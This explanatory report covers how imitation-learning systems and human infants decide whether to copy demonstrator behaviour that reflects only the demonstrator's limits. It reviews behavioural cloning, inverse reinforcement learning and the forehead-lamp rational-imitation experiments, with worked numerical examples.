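# When a learner should copy human behaviour that only reflects human limitations

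## The problem of copying a limited teacher

Many AI systems learn a task from records of people doing it. What people do depends on what they want and on what limits them, such as tiredness, a clumsy program, having only two hands, or not knowing a relevant fact. A system that copies all of their behaviour also copies the effects of those limits, including limits it does not have. Psychologists found this problem in infants who watch adults, and AI researchers later found it in robots and language models. The learner has to work out which parts of a person's behaviour to copy and which parts only reflect what the person could not do.

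Suppose a clerk checks supplier invoices against purchase orders before paying them. The clerk checks nine in ten invoices before four in the afternoon but only one in ten after that, and pays the rest unread. The firm trains an AI assistant on two years of these records, and the assistant learns to stop checking most invoices at four, although it never gets tired. Whether that is a fault depends on why the clerk stopped. The clerk may have been tired, in which case the assistant has copied the effect of a limitation it doesn't have. Or the late invoices may be small repeat orders that another department reconciles the next morning, in which case checking them would waste the assistant's time too. The records contain only times, amounts and whether each invoice was checked, so they fit both explanations.

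Companies have begun to collect such data. In April 2026 Meta told employees about a programme that recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements to help AI models learn routine computer work, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta suspended the programme after protests and an internal data leak, and has not said whether it trained any models on the recordings.

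The afternoon decline also has a real counterpart. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) analysed thousands of food-safety inspections of restaurants and other food businesses. Each successive inspection in an inspector's day produced 3.15% fewer citations for violations. A supplementary analysis ruled out the possibility that inspectors leave cleaner kitchens for last. Ibanez and Toffel attribute the decline to fatigue, though they did not measure fatigue itself. The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, also reports that inspectors cite fewer violations the more time they have already spent inspecting that day.

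The 2017 paper also found 5.07% fewer citations when an inspection might run past the inspector's usual finishing time. That suggests a third explanation for the clerk's behaviour: the clerk may just have wanted to go home. That preference is reasonable, but it concerns the clerk's own evening, and the firm doesn't need an assistant to share it.

The *demonstrator* is the person whose behaviour the learner observes, in this case the clerk. A *limit* is anything that restricts what a person can do, notice, compute, know or communicate, and an *artifact* of a limit is a feature of behaviour that exists only because of that limit. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; the clerk's policy is to check with probability 0.9 before four and 0.1 afterwards. A *reward function* describes in numbers what an agent is trying to achieve, such as points for each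 wrong payment caught minus points for each minute spent. The *planner* is the process, perfect or flawed, that turns a reward function into a policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write p(R) = π, where a planner p, applied to a reward function R, gives a policy π. The planner holds "all the rationality, irrationality, and biases of the human". A tired clerk has the same R all day but a p that gets worse at four o'clock, while a clerk who rightly cares less about invoices that arrive late in the day has a sound p throughout and an R that rates those invoices lower. Both clerks have the same π, which is all the learner sees. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of observation alone can identify the right pair of p and R.

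### What two methods make of the clerk's records

*Behavioural cloning* trains a system to reproduce a demonstrator's actions directly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) traces the idea to work by Pomerleau in 1988. The procedure that Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* is ordinary supervised learning. An engineer collects pairs of situations and actions, chooses a model and a measure of how far its actions differ from the demonstrator's, and adjusts the model to make that measure small.

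A common measure of loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions, which grows as the model gives lower probability to what the demonstrator did. Suppose the records include 1,000 late invoices, of which the clerk checked 100. A model that checks late invoices with probability q has a loss of −100 log q − 900 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.1. This loss treats a choice made from exhaustion the same as one made for good reasons, so the method copies every artifact that its inputs allow it to predict. Collecting more records only makes the estimate of 0.1 more precise.

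Hiding the clock from the model does not help much. If 80% of invoices arrive before four, a model that cannot see the time best matches the clerk by checking each invoice with probability 0.74 (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), so the clerk's slump after four now reduces checking in the morning too. The usual test will not catch the problem, because the records that engineers hold back for testing come from the same clerk and contain the same slump. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other physical systems, warns that demonstrations may contain errors and differences of operator style. It recommends running the learned policy through the whole task as well as measuring how well it predicts, which for the clerk's assistant would mean auditing the invoices it paid.

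Textbooks focus more on another weakness of cloning. A cloned policy makes a small mistake, reaches a situation the demonstrator never faced, makes a bigger mistake there, and drifts further from the demonstrated behaviour. This happens because the policy copies imperfectly, whereas the clerk's assistant would go wrong even if it copied perfectly.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from the behaviour, so that the learner can pursue the same goals in its own way. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction but hasn't learned what to do at junctions the expert never visited. A robot that infers the reward can learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and can use this to plan new routes. The approach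 seems well suited to limited teachers. Gammelli and colleagues point out that the best policy for the expert may not be the best for a learner with a different body or abilities, and *SPLASH!* (2025), a paper on learning long tasks from imperfect demonstrations, notes that recovering the demonstrator's intentions can give a better policy than the demonstrator's own.

What inverse reinforcement learning infers depends on what the learner assumes about the planner. A common assumption is *softmax choice*, under which better actions are exponentially more likely but mistakes still happen. For a choice between two actions, the logarithm of the odds then equals the difference in reward, in units set by how noisy the chooser is. Before four o'clock the odds of a check are 9 to 1, so a check is worth 2.2 more than no check. After four the odds are 1 to 9, so a check is worth 2.2 less. A learner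 that assumes the clerk is equally sharp all day therefore concludes that checking a late invoice is worse than leaving it alone. Because it maximises reward, it checks no late invoices, whereas the cloned assistant checked one in ten. With the wrong planner, inverse reinforcement learning can exaggerate an artifact that plain copying would only reproduce.

If the learner instead assumes that fatigue adds 4.4 to the perceived effort of a check after four, it infers from the same records that a check has a value of 2.2 at every hour. An assistant without fatigue would then check every invoice. Both accounts fit the data equally well. An engineer could also prevent the reward function from depending on the hour, but that only assumes that late invoices matter as much as early ones.

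Psychologists similarly distinguish *imitation*, which is learning the means of a demonstration, from *emulation*, which is learning its ends (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023, *The SocialAI School*). An emulator adopts the goal and works out its own actions, typically by trial and error, according to *Social learning in humans and other animals*. Behavioural cloning is imitation in this sense. Inverse reinforcement learning is closer to emulation, though it involves inferring everything the demonstrator was weighing up, not only the visible result. Engineers use the words more loosely. Gammelli and colleagues call both methods "imitation learning", while *SPLASH!* uses that name only for copying the policy. Human children do not consistently do either. They sometimes *overimitate*, copying steps that contribute nothing to the result, and at other times imitate *rationally*, as when infants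 used their hands for a task that an adult with tied hands had done with the head.

### Five kinds of limit

Limits differ in how easily a learner can spot them, and it helps to sort them with that in mind.

The limits of a teacher's body or situation are often easy to see. Tinka, a male chimpanzee in Uganda's Budongo forest, has almost complete paralysis of both hands from snare injuries and cannot scratch his back. Instead, he grips a hanging vine with his foot, pulls it taut and rubs himself against it. Hobaiter and Byrne (2010), in *Able-Bodied Wild Chimpanzees Imitate a Motor Procedure Used by a Disabled Individual*, filmed seven healthy young chimpanzees doing the same, although they could have scratched with their hands. The young chimpanzees that picked up the habit had spent more than twice as long with Tinka as those that did not. Unlike Tinka, the imitators normally tightened the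 vine with a hand. Hobaiter and Byrne do not know why the young chimpanzees copied him, but they compare the case to right-handed children who pick up a hooked writing position from a left-handed teacher.

Tools and interfaces impose limits too, and whether a learner needs the resulting habits depends on whether it shares those limits. Suppose the clerk retypes each invoice number into a spreadsheet because the accounting program has no search function. An assistant with direct access to the database has no reason to do the same, but one that must work through the same screens does. This is presumably why Meta wanted recordings of dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

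The food inspectors are probably limited by fatigue, which comes and goes. A learner can therefore compare how the same person behaves when fresh and when tired, provided that the work is similar at both times.

Limits of attention and computation are harder to deal with because they are permanent. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives the Rubik's cube as an example. A computer with a gigantic lookup table can solve any scrambled cube in at most 20 moves. The fastest human solvers use methods of around 50 moves, with intermediate goals such as finishing one side first. Nobody ever sees a person solve cubes with unlimited computation, so the learner has no example of the same solver without the limit to compare against. The 50-move method is still the better one for people, because it fits in a short booklet and a human brain can carry it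 out.

The last kind of limitation involves information and communication. People act on what they happen to know, and they cannot copy their knowledge directly to someone else. The clerk writes a note on every unfinished file so that a colleague can pick it up in the morning, but two copies of one assistant could share the file's whole state without a note. Missing information is a particular problem for a learner because a record of what the clerk did rarely includes what the clerk didn't know.

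Griffiths derives much of human intelligence, including rapid learning, subgoals, teaching and language, from limits on time, computation and communication. By limited time he means that everything a person knows must come from less than a million hours of experience, so this report groups it with limits on information. His argument is a reason to be careful with the word "artifact", because a feature of behaviour can exist because of a limit and still be an excellent response to it. To decide whether to copy such a feature, the learner has to know whether it faces the same limit.

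### Copy, drop, replace or ask

A learner that suspects an artifact has four options. In the case of Tinka's vine, a young chimpanzee can *copy* the technique, *drop* it and do nothing about the itch, or *replace* it by scratching with a hand, which serves the same goal. A learner with language can also *ask* Tinka why he uses the vine.

Whether the assistant should copy the clerk's skipped checks depends on how likely it is that the clerk was tired and how much each mistake would cost. Suppose a check costs the firm 50 cents of effort and, if late invoices are as error-prone as early ones, skipping it loses $10 on average. Copying the clerk then costs a net $9.50 per invoice if the clerk was tired, while checking wastes 50 cents if the clerk was right to skip. The expected losses are equal when the probability of tiredness is 5%, so the assistant should copy the clerk only if it is at least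 95% sure that the clerk had a good reason. That threshold changes with the amounts involved, and could be much lower where needless checks delay urgent payments.

The clerk's assistant drops the artifact by treating the afternoon like the morning, and a wrong guess wastes half a dollar. The same mistake can do more harm elsewhere, because demonstrations carry knowledge that nobody wrote down. *Physical AI* gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Suppose the clerk always lets the first invoice from a new supplier sit for a day. The delay looks like backlog, but if it gives the bank time to flag a fraudulent account, an assistant that removes it will pay the fraudsters before the bank can act.

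Replacement has the largest potential benefit, but it is also the hardest option because the learner must have the goal right. An assistant might decide that the clerk's checks exist to catch wrong totals, and compare every total with its purchase order in a second, at any hour. But the clerk, reading each invoice by eye, may also have been noticing when a supplier's bank details had changed. The assistant would check totals better than the clerk but lose this safeguard, because the records showed only a single tick for both checks.

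Asking the clerk seems to take less effort, since one answer can settle the matter for thousands of invoices, but the learner must ask the right question at the right time. Gammelli and colleagues describe methods in which a system estimates its confidence in each situation and requests a fresh demonstration when confidence falls below a threshold. The clerk's assistant might never send such a request, because it predicts "no check" after four o'clock as confidently as it predicts "check" before. If it did ask what to do with an invoice at half past four, a tired clerk would tell it to pay. A better question is whether the clerk would check the same invoice at ten in the morning. Even then, the clerk may not know, or may not want to tell an employer about dozing through the last hour of the day.

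## What infants do when the demonstrator's hands are full

The best-known experiments on copying a limited teacher use a lamp, a blanket and infants just over a year old. An adult switches on the lamp with her forehead, and sometimes the infant can see that her hands are occupied with the blanket. One-year-olds can't explain how they interpret this, so psychologists change the adult's situation and count how many infants copy her.

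### The forehead and the lamp

Meltzoff (1988), in *Infant Imitation After a 1-Week Delay*, first used the task to test memory, so he needed an action so unusual that infants would produce it only if they remembered seeing it. He chose leaning forward from the waist and touching the top of a box with the forehead, which lit a bulb under a translucent orange panel. None of the more than two dozen infants in pilot work had done this spontaneously. Twelve 14-month-olds each watched an experimenter do it three times in 20 seconds, along with five less unusual actions on other toys. They could not reach the box themselves.

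When the infants came back a week later, eight of the 12 touched the panel with their heads or leaned to within about 10 cm of it. None of the 24 infants in two comparison groups did. Half of these 24 had never seen the box, and the other half had seen it light up while the experimenter held its sides and worked a hidden foot switch, so they knew it could light up but had no reason to connect the light with a head touch.

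This is good evidence that the infants remembered the action, but it doesn't explain why they copied it. An emulator, who only wants the light, would press the panel with a hand, which is easier and more familiar. Meltzoff's scorers recorded only the head movement, and he had disconnected the light for the second visit, so no infant could discover that a hand would have worked.

Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, suspected the infants had noticed that the experimenter's hands were free. Seeing her bend down to use her head anyway, they might have inferred that the head had some advantage. To test this, the researchers gave the adult a reason not to use her hands in front of some infants but not others. They tested 27 infants of the same age, with a touch-sensitive lamp on top of the box. For 14 infants, the adult pretended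 to be freezing and held a blanket around herself with both hands. For the other 13, she let the blanket hang from her shoulders and kept her hands in view. She then lit the lamp with her forehead three times, in the same way for both groups.

A week later, nine of the 13 infants who had seen free hands copied the head touch. Only three of the 14 who had seen full hands did. Later papers quote this result as 69% against 21%. (Gergely and colleagues printed 75% and 27% in 2001, but those percentages do not fit their own counts.)

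Every infant in both groups also pressed the lamp with a hand at least once. Of the 12 infants who copied the head touch, nine had already switched the lamp on by hand. So the infants used the hand, saw it work, and then, if the adult's hands had been free, most of them tried the head too instead of choosing between the two. An infant loses almost nothing by trying both methods on a harmless lamp. The clerk's assistant has to choose, because it cannot both check an invoice and leave it unchecked.

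The groups were so small that two infants could have changed whether the difference was statistically significant. If one infant in each group had done the opposite, the counts would have been eight of 13 and four of 14, and the test that Gergely and colleagues used would have given a p-value of about 0.085. This means that a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 12 if the adult's hands were irrelevant, compared with the usual threshold of one in 20.

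### The principle of rational action

Gergely and colleagues explained the result with the *principle of rational action*: infants expect anyone with a goal to pursue it by the most efficient action the situation allows. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely describe the principle as a link between the goal, the action and the constraints of the situation. An observer who knows any two can work out what the third should be.

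Some of the evidence for the principle came from experiments without any copying. Psychologists often measure how long infants look at an event, on the assumption that they look longer at what they did not expect. Gergely, Csibra and their co-workers repeatedly showed infants a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle, then removed the barrier. Infants of 9 and 12 months, but not 6 months, looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it took a straight path, even though the straight path was new to them.

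With the lamp, the infant applies the principle first to the adult and then to itself. If the adult's hands are full, using her forehead is the best way she has to turn on the lamp, which explains her action. The infant then considers its own situation, in which a hand is free and easier to use. If the adult's hands are free, her forehead looks like a poor choice. An infant that still believes she is being efficient has to suppose that using the head has some advantage the infant cannot see yet, and trying it is a way to find out. This is *rational imitation*, which means copying an unusual action only when the demonstrator's situation does not explain it. AI researchers have since expressed this inference as a probability calculation.

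This explanation is weakest when the demonstrator's hands are free. Király and Gergely, who had both worked on the original experiment, later made this criticism. Whether infants drop the head touch or keep it, the result counts as evidence for the principle, since infants who keep it must have assumed a hidden reason. Király and colleagues concluded that this made the appeal to rationality impossible to falsify.

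### Younger infants and a toy dog

Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, used a toy dog and a cardboard house instead of the lamp and blanket. An adult walked the dog up to the house and made it jump in through the chimney. For 16 infants the door was shut, and the adult nudged the dog against it before making it jump. For another 16 the door was open, and the adult made the same movements with the dog in front of the empty doorway. The door was always open when the infants got the dog. Of those who had seen it open during the demonstration, 13 used the chimney in at least one of two trials, compared with seven of those who had seen it shut.

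The adult in this experiment wore the same clothes and moved her body in the same way for both groups, so the experiment is a useful check on explanations that depend on the blanket. But the difference appeared mainly in the second trial, after the infants had watched the demonstration again, and Schwier and colleagues left out another 15 infants who were fussy or lost interest. The result may also have a simpler explanation. Infants in the closed-door group saw the door open just before their turn, and a door that has just opened may be more inviting than one that was open from the start.

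Zmyj, Daum and Aschersleben (2009) repeated the lamp task with infants of 9 and 12 months. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) summarises their results. The 12-month-olds took the adult's situation into account when her hands were tied to the table, but not when they were only covered. The 9-month-olds did not take it into account in either case. If infants do reason about constraints, the youngest who can do so apparently need the constraint to be obvious.

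The pattern also seems to hold within individual infants. In another experiment, each 14-month-old watched an adult switch on a light-box and a sound-box with her forehead or by sitting on them, once with her hands free and once with them full. The infants copied the odd actions more often when her hands had been free. This makes it less likely that the original result came from a chance difference between two small groups of children.

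### Distraction by the blanket

An adult clutching a blanket cannot use her hands freely, but she also looks strange. An infant busy looking at the blanket may take in less of what she does with her head, and so have less to copy. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, called this *perceptual distraction* and looked for situations in which it and the principle of rational action would lead to opposite predictions.

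They first repeated the two original conditions and got much the same result. With free hands, 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch, and with full hands 4 of 14 did. Then they added a condition in which the adult wrapped herself in the blanket before a five-minute warm-up game with a ball. She kicked the ball instead of throwing it, and relied on the parent's help once she was sitting at the table. By the time she lit the lamp, the infants had grown used to the blanket and had had plenty of time to see that her hands were unavailable. Under the rational account, few infants should have copied her, but 11 of 15 did, about the same proportion as with free hands.

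In the last condition, the adult's hands were free, but she placed a box with a red smiley face on the table on each side of her to distract the infants. Eight of 15 infants copied the head touch. This proportion is lower than 10 of 14, as Beisert and colleagues had predicted, but in groups this small the difference could easily be chance. So could the difference from the four of 14 who copied an adult with full hands.

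Beisert and colleagues concluded that their findings rule out rational imitation as an explanation, but that is too strong for a result that rests mostly on one group of 15 infants. The warm-up game is also open to another reading. An adult who spends five minutes kicking a ball while holding a blanket she could put down at any time may stop looking constrained. Infants might then see her as someone who does things without her hands, and consider her use of her forehead worth copying.

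Gergely and colleagues had some earlier evidence that the infants had noticed the head touch. Of the 11 infants who did not copy the adult with full hands, six pointed at her a week later, often smiling or giggling, and then lit the lamp by hand. Gergely and colleagues took this to mean that the infants remembered her funny action and chose not to repeat it. But she had also been wrapped in a blanket, and the infants may have pointed at her because they remembered that.

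### Hands on the table

Another explanation involves balance. A 14-month-old who bends down to a lamp puts both hands on the table to stay steady. In the original experiment, the adult with free hands also had them on the table, so her movement looked more like the infant's own than that of the adult holding the blanket. Paulus, Hunnius and co-workers, including Bekkering from the original team, proposed in 2011 that this match explains the difference in copying. In *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?*, Paulus (2012) explains the mechanism, called *motor resonance*. Watching an action activates the observer's own motor system, more strongly if the observer can already perform that action. Stronger activation makes copying more likely, and the infant doesn't need to work out the adult's reasons.

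Paulus and his co-workers separated where the adult's hands were from whether she could use them. Heimann and colleagues describe the conditions. In one, the adult's hands were on the table but occupied, each resting on a ball. In another, she held her free hands up in the air. In a third, her free hands hung out of sight under a blanket fastened with a large button. Infants copied the head touch most often when the adult's hands were on the table, whether or not they were holding balls. In a later experiment, the lamp stood where infants could lean forward without supporting themselves, and the difference between conditions disappeared.

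Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, defended the rational account against these results. They make a good point that infants may not know what a button on a blanket does, and that an adult whose hands are hidden under a blanket looks a lot like one who is holding it shut.

Buttelmann and Zmyj have more difficulty explaining a condition in which the adult first pressed the lamp with her hand, which did nothing, and then lit it with her forehead. The head was the only method that worked, yet fewer infants copied it than when the adult's hands had been free and she had used only her head. Buttelmann and Zmyj reply that the lamp was switched off when the infants got it, so they may have tried a hand, seen no light and decided that the lamp was broken. But the infants had just watched a hand fail. If they had followed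 the demonstration, they should have expected the lamp to stay dark when they pressed it by hand, and that should have given them a reason to try the head. Buttelmann and Zmyj also say that the rational account makes no clear prediction for this case, which protects the account from this result but makes it less useful.

Motor resonance does not easily explain the results of other experiments. In the warm-up condition that Beisert and colleagues added, the adult's hands were inside the blanket, away from the table, but most infants still copied her. In the 2009 experiment, the adult's hands were tied to the table, the position that should favour copying on this account, yet the 12-month-olds copied her less. Király and colleagues also examined 28 infants who had copied the head touch and found that their movements bore little resemblance to the adult's. Only three used the forehead on their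 first attempt. Ten used the mouth, others used the nose or a cheek, and eight only brought their heads near the lamp. These infants seem to have learned that the head should go to the lamp and worked out the movement for themselves.

Paulus also argued more generally that infants can't imitate rationally because they lack the necessary abilities. An infant would have to judge what another person is able to do, relate that person's body to its own, and consider what she could have done instead. Much older children struggle with such tasks. Children of two and a half had difficulty choosing a suitable helper, such as a tall person to fetch something from a high cupboard. When 20-month-olds watched someone put a sticker on another person, they found the matching place on their own bodies only about 20% of the time. Three- and four-year-olds who had seen a ball roll down a forked tube were asked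 whether it could have come out anywhere else. They were right 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

These comparisons are less damaging than they look, because each task requires a child to respond to an experimenter's question or request, while an infant with a lamp only has to act. A 14-month-old who copies a head touch has also matched an adult's head to its own, despite what the sticker task suggests. Paulus distinguishes practical knowledge of how to move from reasoning about bodies, and would put the head touch in the first category. But infants might judge efficiency in an equally practical way, by finding one action easier than another, without the reasoning an adult would use to justify the choice. Paulus is right, however, that the principle of rational action describes the judgement infants are supposed to make but doesn't explain how they make it.

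### Dogs and chimpanzees

Similar results in animals have sharpened the dispute, because few people would credit a dog with elaborate reasoning about someone else's options. In *Popperian Dogs*, Huber (2026) reviews an experiment in which dogs watched another dog pull a rod with her paw, although dogs normally prefer to use the mouth. The watching dogs used their mouths when the demonstrator was carrying a ball in hers, but copied the paw action when her mouth was empty. Huber regards this as selective imitation based on inference, but leaves open whether the dogs attributed any thoughts to the demonstrator. They might have needed only what they could see, which was the rod, the paw and the ball. Beisert and colleagues prefer a less demanding explanation and point to later work by Kaminski and co-workers that supports one.

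Buttelmann and co-workers also reported rational imitation in *enculturated* chimpanzees. Subiaul (2016), in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, uses this word for apes that people have raised, or have trained in language or imitation. Subiaul finds that even these apes copy familiar actions much better than new ones, so experimenters have to choose actions carefully. Paulus finds the chimpanzee result puzzling because of five experiments by Vonk and Subiaul. In these, chimpanzees could ask either of two people for a tray of food, but only one person was able to pass it to them. The chimpanzees did not reliably ask that person. If they can't tell who is able to move a tray, it is hard to see how they could allow for a demonstrator's full hands.

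Wild chimpanzees don't always make this allowance either, as the young ones that took up Tinka's vine technique show.

### Whether the adult is showing the infant something

In nearly all of the lamp experiments, the adult talks to the infant, calls its name and makes eye contact, so she is plainly giving a demonstration. Király and colleagues tested whether this matters with 69 infants aged 14 months, divided into four groups.

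Half the infants got the usual demonstration from an adult across the table. Of these, 11 of 17 copied the head touch when her hands were free and 4 of 17 when they were full, a pattern similar to that in the earlier experiments. The other infants played with a parent on the floor about two metres away. The adult came in, went to the table without looking at or speaking to the infant, and lit the lamp with her forehead three times. She used a buzzer to get the infant's attention, and a hidden light showed her when the infant was watching. Here, 5 of 17 infants copied her when her hands were free and 8 of 18 when they were full. This difference was in the opposite direction, but it was small and well within chance.

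Király and colleagues explain this with a theory called *natural pedagogy*. According to the theory, infants take eye contact and direct speech as signs that someone is about to teach them something worth knowing, and they are then willing to learn methods whose point they cannot see. Many human customs involve such methods. For example, eating with the hands is easier than eating with a fork, so a child who needed a reason to use the fork would be slow to learn table manners. When the adult's hands are free, infants learn that the lamp lights up when touched and also that one is supposed to touch it with the head. When her hands are full, they can see why she used her head, so they learn only that the lamp lights up when touched.

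In this version, the principle of rational action still applies but accounts for less of what infants do. They use it to discount the parts of an action that a constraint explains. They copy the rest because an adult has taught it to them, even if they don't suspect that using the head works better. This is closer to the overimitation seen in older children.

A second experiment tested two other explanations. If infants copied anything an adult showed them, they should also copy a head movement that had no effect. Only one of 14 infants copied the adult when she stopped about 2 cm short of the lamp and it stayed dark. If infants copied mainly to please the adult, they should stop when she was absent. A week after an ordinary demonstration, nine of 13 infants copied the head touch with the adult present and nine of 18 did so without her. Király and colleagues found no significant difference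 and concluded that the infants had learned something about the lamp. The groups were small, so the adult's presence could still make some difference.

They also took their results as evidence against the distraction account. The blanket was equally odd in both situations, yet it seemed to reduce copying only when the adult addressed the infant. Infants who copied her had watched her for an average of 34.4 seconds, and those who didn't for 34.1. Neither point is decisive. When the adult didn't address the infant, copying was already down to 29% with her hands free, which left little room for the blanket to reduce it further. And an infant staring at the blanket is still looking at the adult, so total watching time cannot show which part of her held its attention.

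If the effect of teaching is real, it matters for machines that learn from people. Learning from the clerk's two years of invoice records is more like watching someone work than being taught, because the clerk was not showing anyone how to do the job. A teacher who knows that someone is learning can leave out the yawns and shortcuts, or explain them, but nobody has done this for logs of ordinary work.

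### How much the counts support

Heimann and colleagues expected to confirm the original result but did not. They tested 63 infants in two studies, one in a laboratory with infants of about 16 months and one in homes and day-care centres with infants of about 13 months. The infants copied the head touch from memory, though only two of 41 had produced it without a demonstration. They copied it at the same rate, 46%, whether the adult's hands were visible (12 of 26 infants) or covered by a blanket (17 of 37).

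The discrepancy may arise because the adult in these studies put on the blanket without shivering or saying that she was cold. Infants would then see no evident reason for her to keep hold of it, which makes the constraint much weaker. Heimann and colleagues mention this possibility, though they add that the 2009 experiment with 12-month-olds found an effect without any spoken explanation. In that experiment, however, the adult's hands were tied down. The rival accounts do not explain the result any better. If the blanket distracts infants, it should do so whether or not the adult says she is cold, and hands under a blanket do not match an infant's hands on a table.

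The original effect looks fairly solid in the form in which Gergely and colleagues first tested it. Across their experiment, the repetition by Beisert and colleagues, and the groups that Király and colleagues addressed directly, 30 of 44 infants (68%) copied an adult whose hands were free, and 11 of 45 (24%) copied an adult whose hands were full. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, though two of the three experiments come from overlapping teams. Including the infants that Heimann and colleagues tested narrows the gap to 60% against 34%.

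The cause is much less certain. Each account explains at least one experiment badly, and the evidence against it usually comes from a single group of about 15 infants, where one or two restless children can shift the result by several percentage points. A much larger experiment that varied the blanket, the position of the hands and the adult's apparent reason independently would help. Heimann and colleagues cite an attempt to combine the rational and motor accounts. Its proponents thought both had some support and that a full theory would need to include the social side of the demonstration.

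The lamp experiments show that to decide correctly whether to copy an action, a learner needs to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, what else the demonstrator could have done, and what the learner itself can do. In the lamp task, an infant can see all of this from its parent's lap. Psychologists still disagree about whether infants combine these facts by reasoning about efficiency or reach much the same behaviour through attention, balance and a readiness to be taught.

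## Inferring what a person values when the constraint is visible

Infants in the lamp experiments could see whether the adult's hands were free. Cognitive scientists have expressed the judgement those infants may have been making as a calculation that a machine can do, even if infants reason differently. The learner uses the action and the visible constraint to estimate how likely it is that the demonstrator valued the action itself.

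### Reward minus cost

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum describe the general method in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). In inverse planning, an observer uses a person's situation and actions to work out which goal would have led a sensible person to act that way.

The observer assumes that the demonstrator judges each available action a by its *utility*, which is reward minus cost:

U(a) = R(a) − C(a)

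R(a) is how much the demonstrator values what the action brings about, and C(a) is the effort, time or risk involved. Constraints raise C(a). It is high for an action that uses a hand holding a blanket shut, and so high for one that uses a hand tied to a table that no value of R(a) could make up for it.

The observer also assumes softmax choice, which in full is:

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b))

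The sum runs over every available action b. The parameter β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the demonstrator becomes almost certain to pick the best action.

The observer then compares hypotheses about what the demonstrator values, using Bayes' rule:

P(values | action, situation) ∝ P(action | values, situation) × P(values)

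Observing an action raises the probability of the hypotheses that made it likely and lowers that of the others. The last factor, the *prior*, is how plausible a hypothesis was before the demonstration.

Finally, the learner chooses its own action using the values it has inferred, but with its own costs in place of the demonstrator's. This helps it avoid copying artifacts, since an action that made sense only under the demonstrator's costs will usually look like a poor choice under the learner's.

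Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, argue that people reason about each other in roughly this way from early childhood. Their main addition is that costs differ from person to person, so an observer may have to infer costs and rewards together. A separate paper with the same main title found that such a model matched people's judgements better than one that inferred only goals. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues stress that their theory describes how people explain choices, and that real choices often depart from it. A machine that uses the same model will therefore misinterpret people wherever their choices depart from it.

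### The head touch in numbers

Suppose pressing the lamp with a free hand takes 1 unit of effort and bending down to use the forehead takes 3. If the adult is holding a blanket around herself, using a hand is as bad as 6 units of effort, because she has to let go and get cold. The light is worth the same however she turns it on, so its value cancels out of the comparison.

The learner considers two hypotheses. Either the adult wants only the light, or using her head is worth an extra 4 to her, perhaps because it works better in some way the learner cannot see. The learner gives the second hypothesis a prior of 0.2 and sets β to 1.

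If the adult's hands are free and she wants only the light, using her head is 2 worse than using her hand, so softmax gives it a probability of 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12. If she also values using her head, it is 2 better, and the probability is 0.88. The same calculation with full hands gives the second column of figures.

| | Hands free | Hands full |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a head touch if she wants only the light | 0.12 | 0.95 |
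| Probability of a head touch if she also values using her head | 0.88 | 0.999 |
| Ratio of the second probability to the first | 7.4 | 1.05 |
| Probability that she values using her head, after one head touch | 0.65 | 0.21 |

With full hands, the adult would almost certainly have used her head whatever she valued, so seeing her do it gives the learner almost no evidence for or against her valuing it. The learner's probability that she values using her head barely moves from its prior of 0.2.

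The learner's hands are free, so using a hand carries a penalty of 1 and using its head carries a penalty of 3. After seeing an adult with free hands, it expects a bonus of 0.65 × 4, or 2.6, from using its head. That reduces the net penalty to 0.4, which is less than the penalty for using a hand, so it copies her. After seeing an adult with full hands, it expects a bonus of only 0.8, which leaves a net penalty of 2.2 for using its head, so it uses its hand. If the learner were holding a blanket too, it would use its head in both cases, because using a hand would carry a penalty of 6.

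This assumes that whatever makes using the head worthwhile for the adult would also benefit the learner. If she just enjoys touching lamps with her forehead, the learner has no reason to join in. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, found that people consider whether another's preferences match their own when deciding whom to copy. In their online game, players watched two simulated agents that preferred different gem colours, then collected coloured gems worth different numbers of points. When the gems were hidden and players could see only which way each agent went, 63 of 72 followed the agent whose earlier choices suited their own scoring. Most players kept following the same agent when the gems were new and of unknown value. However, each step carried the same penalty for every agent, so the experiment did not test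 whether people also allow for differences in ability.

If the learner also chooses by softmax, it copies the head touch 64% of the time after seeing an adult do it with free hands and 24% of the time after seeing an adult do it with full hands. In the pooled data, infants copied it 68% and 24% of the time. The close match is a coincidence, because the costs are invented and a model with this many adjustable numbers can match two percentages in many ways. The adults in those experiments lit the lamp three times. If the learner treats each time as a separate choice, the probability that an adult with free hands values using her head rises to 0.99, and predicted copying rises to 88%. With full hands, three demonstrations raise the probability only to 0.22.

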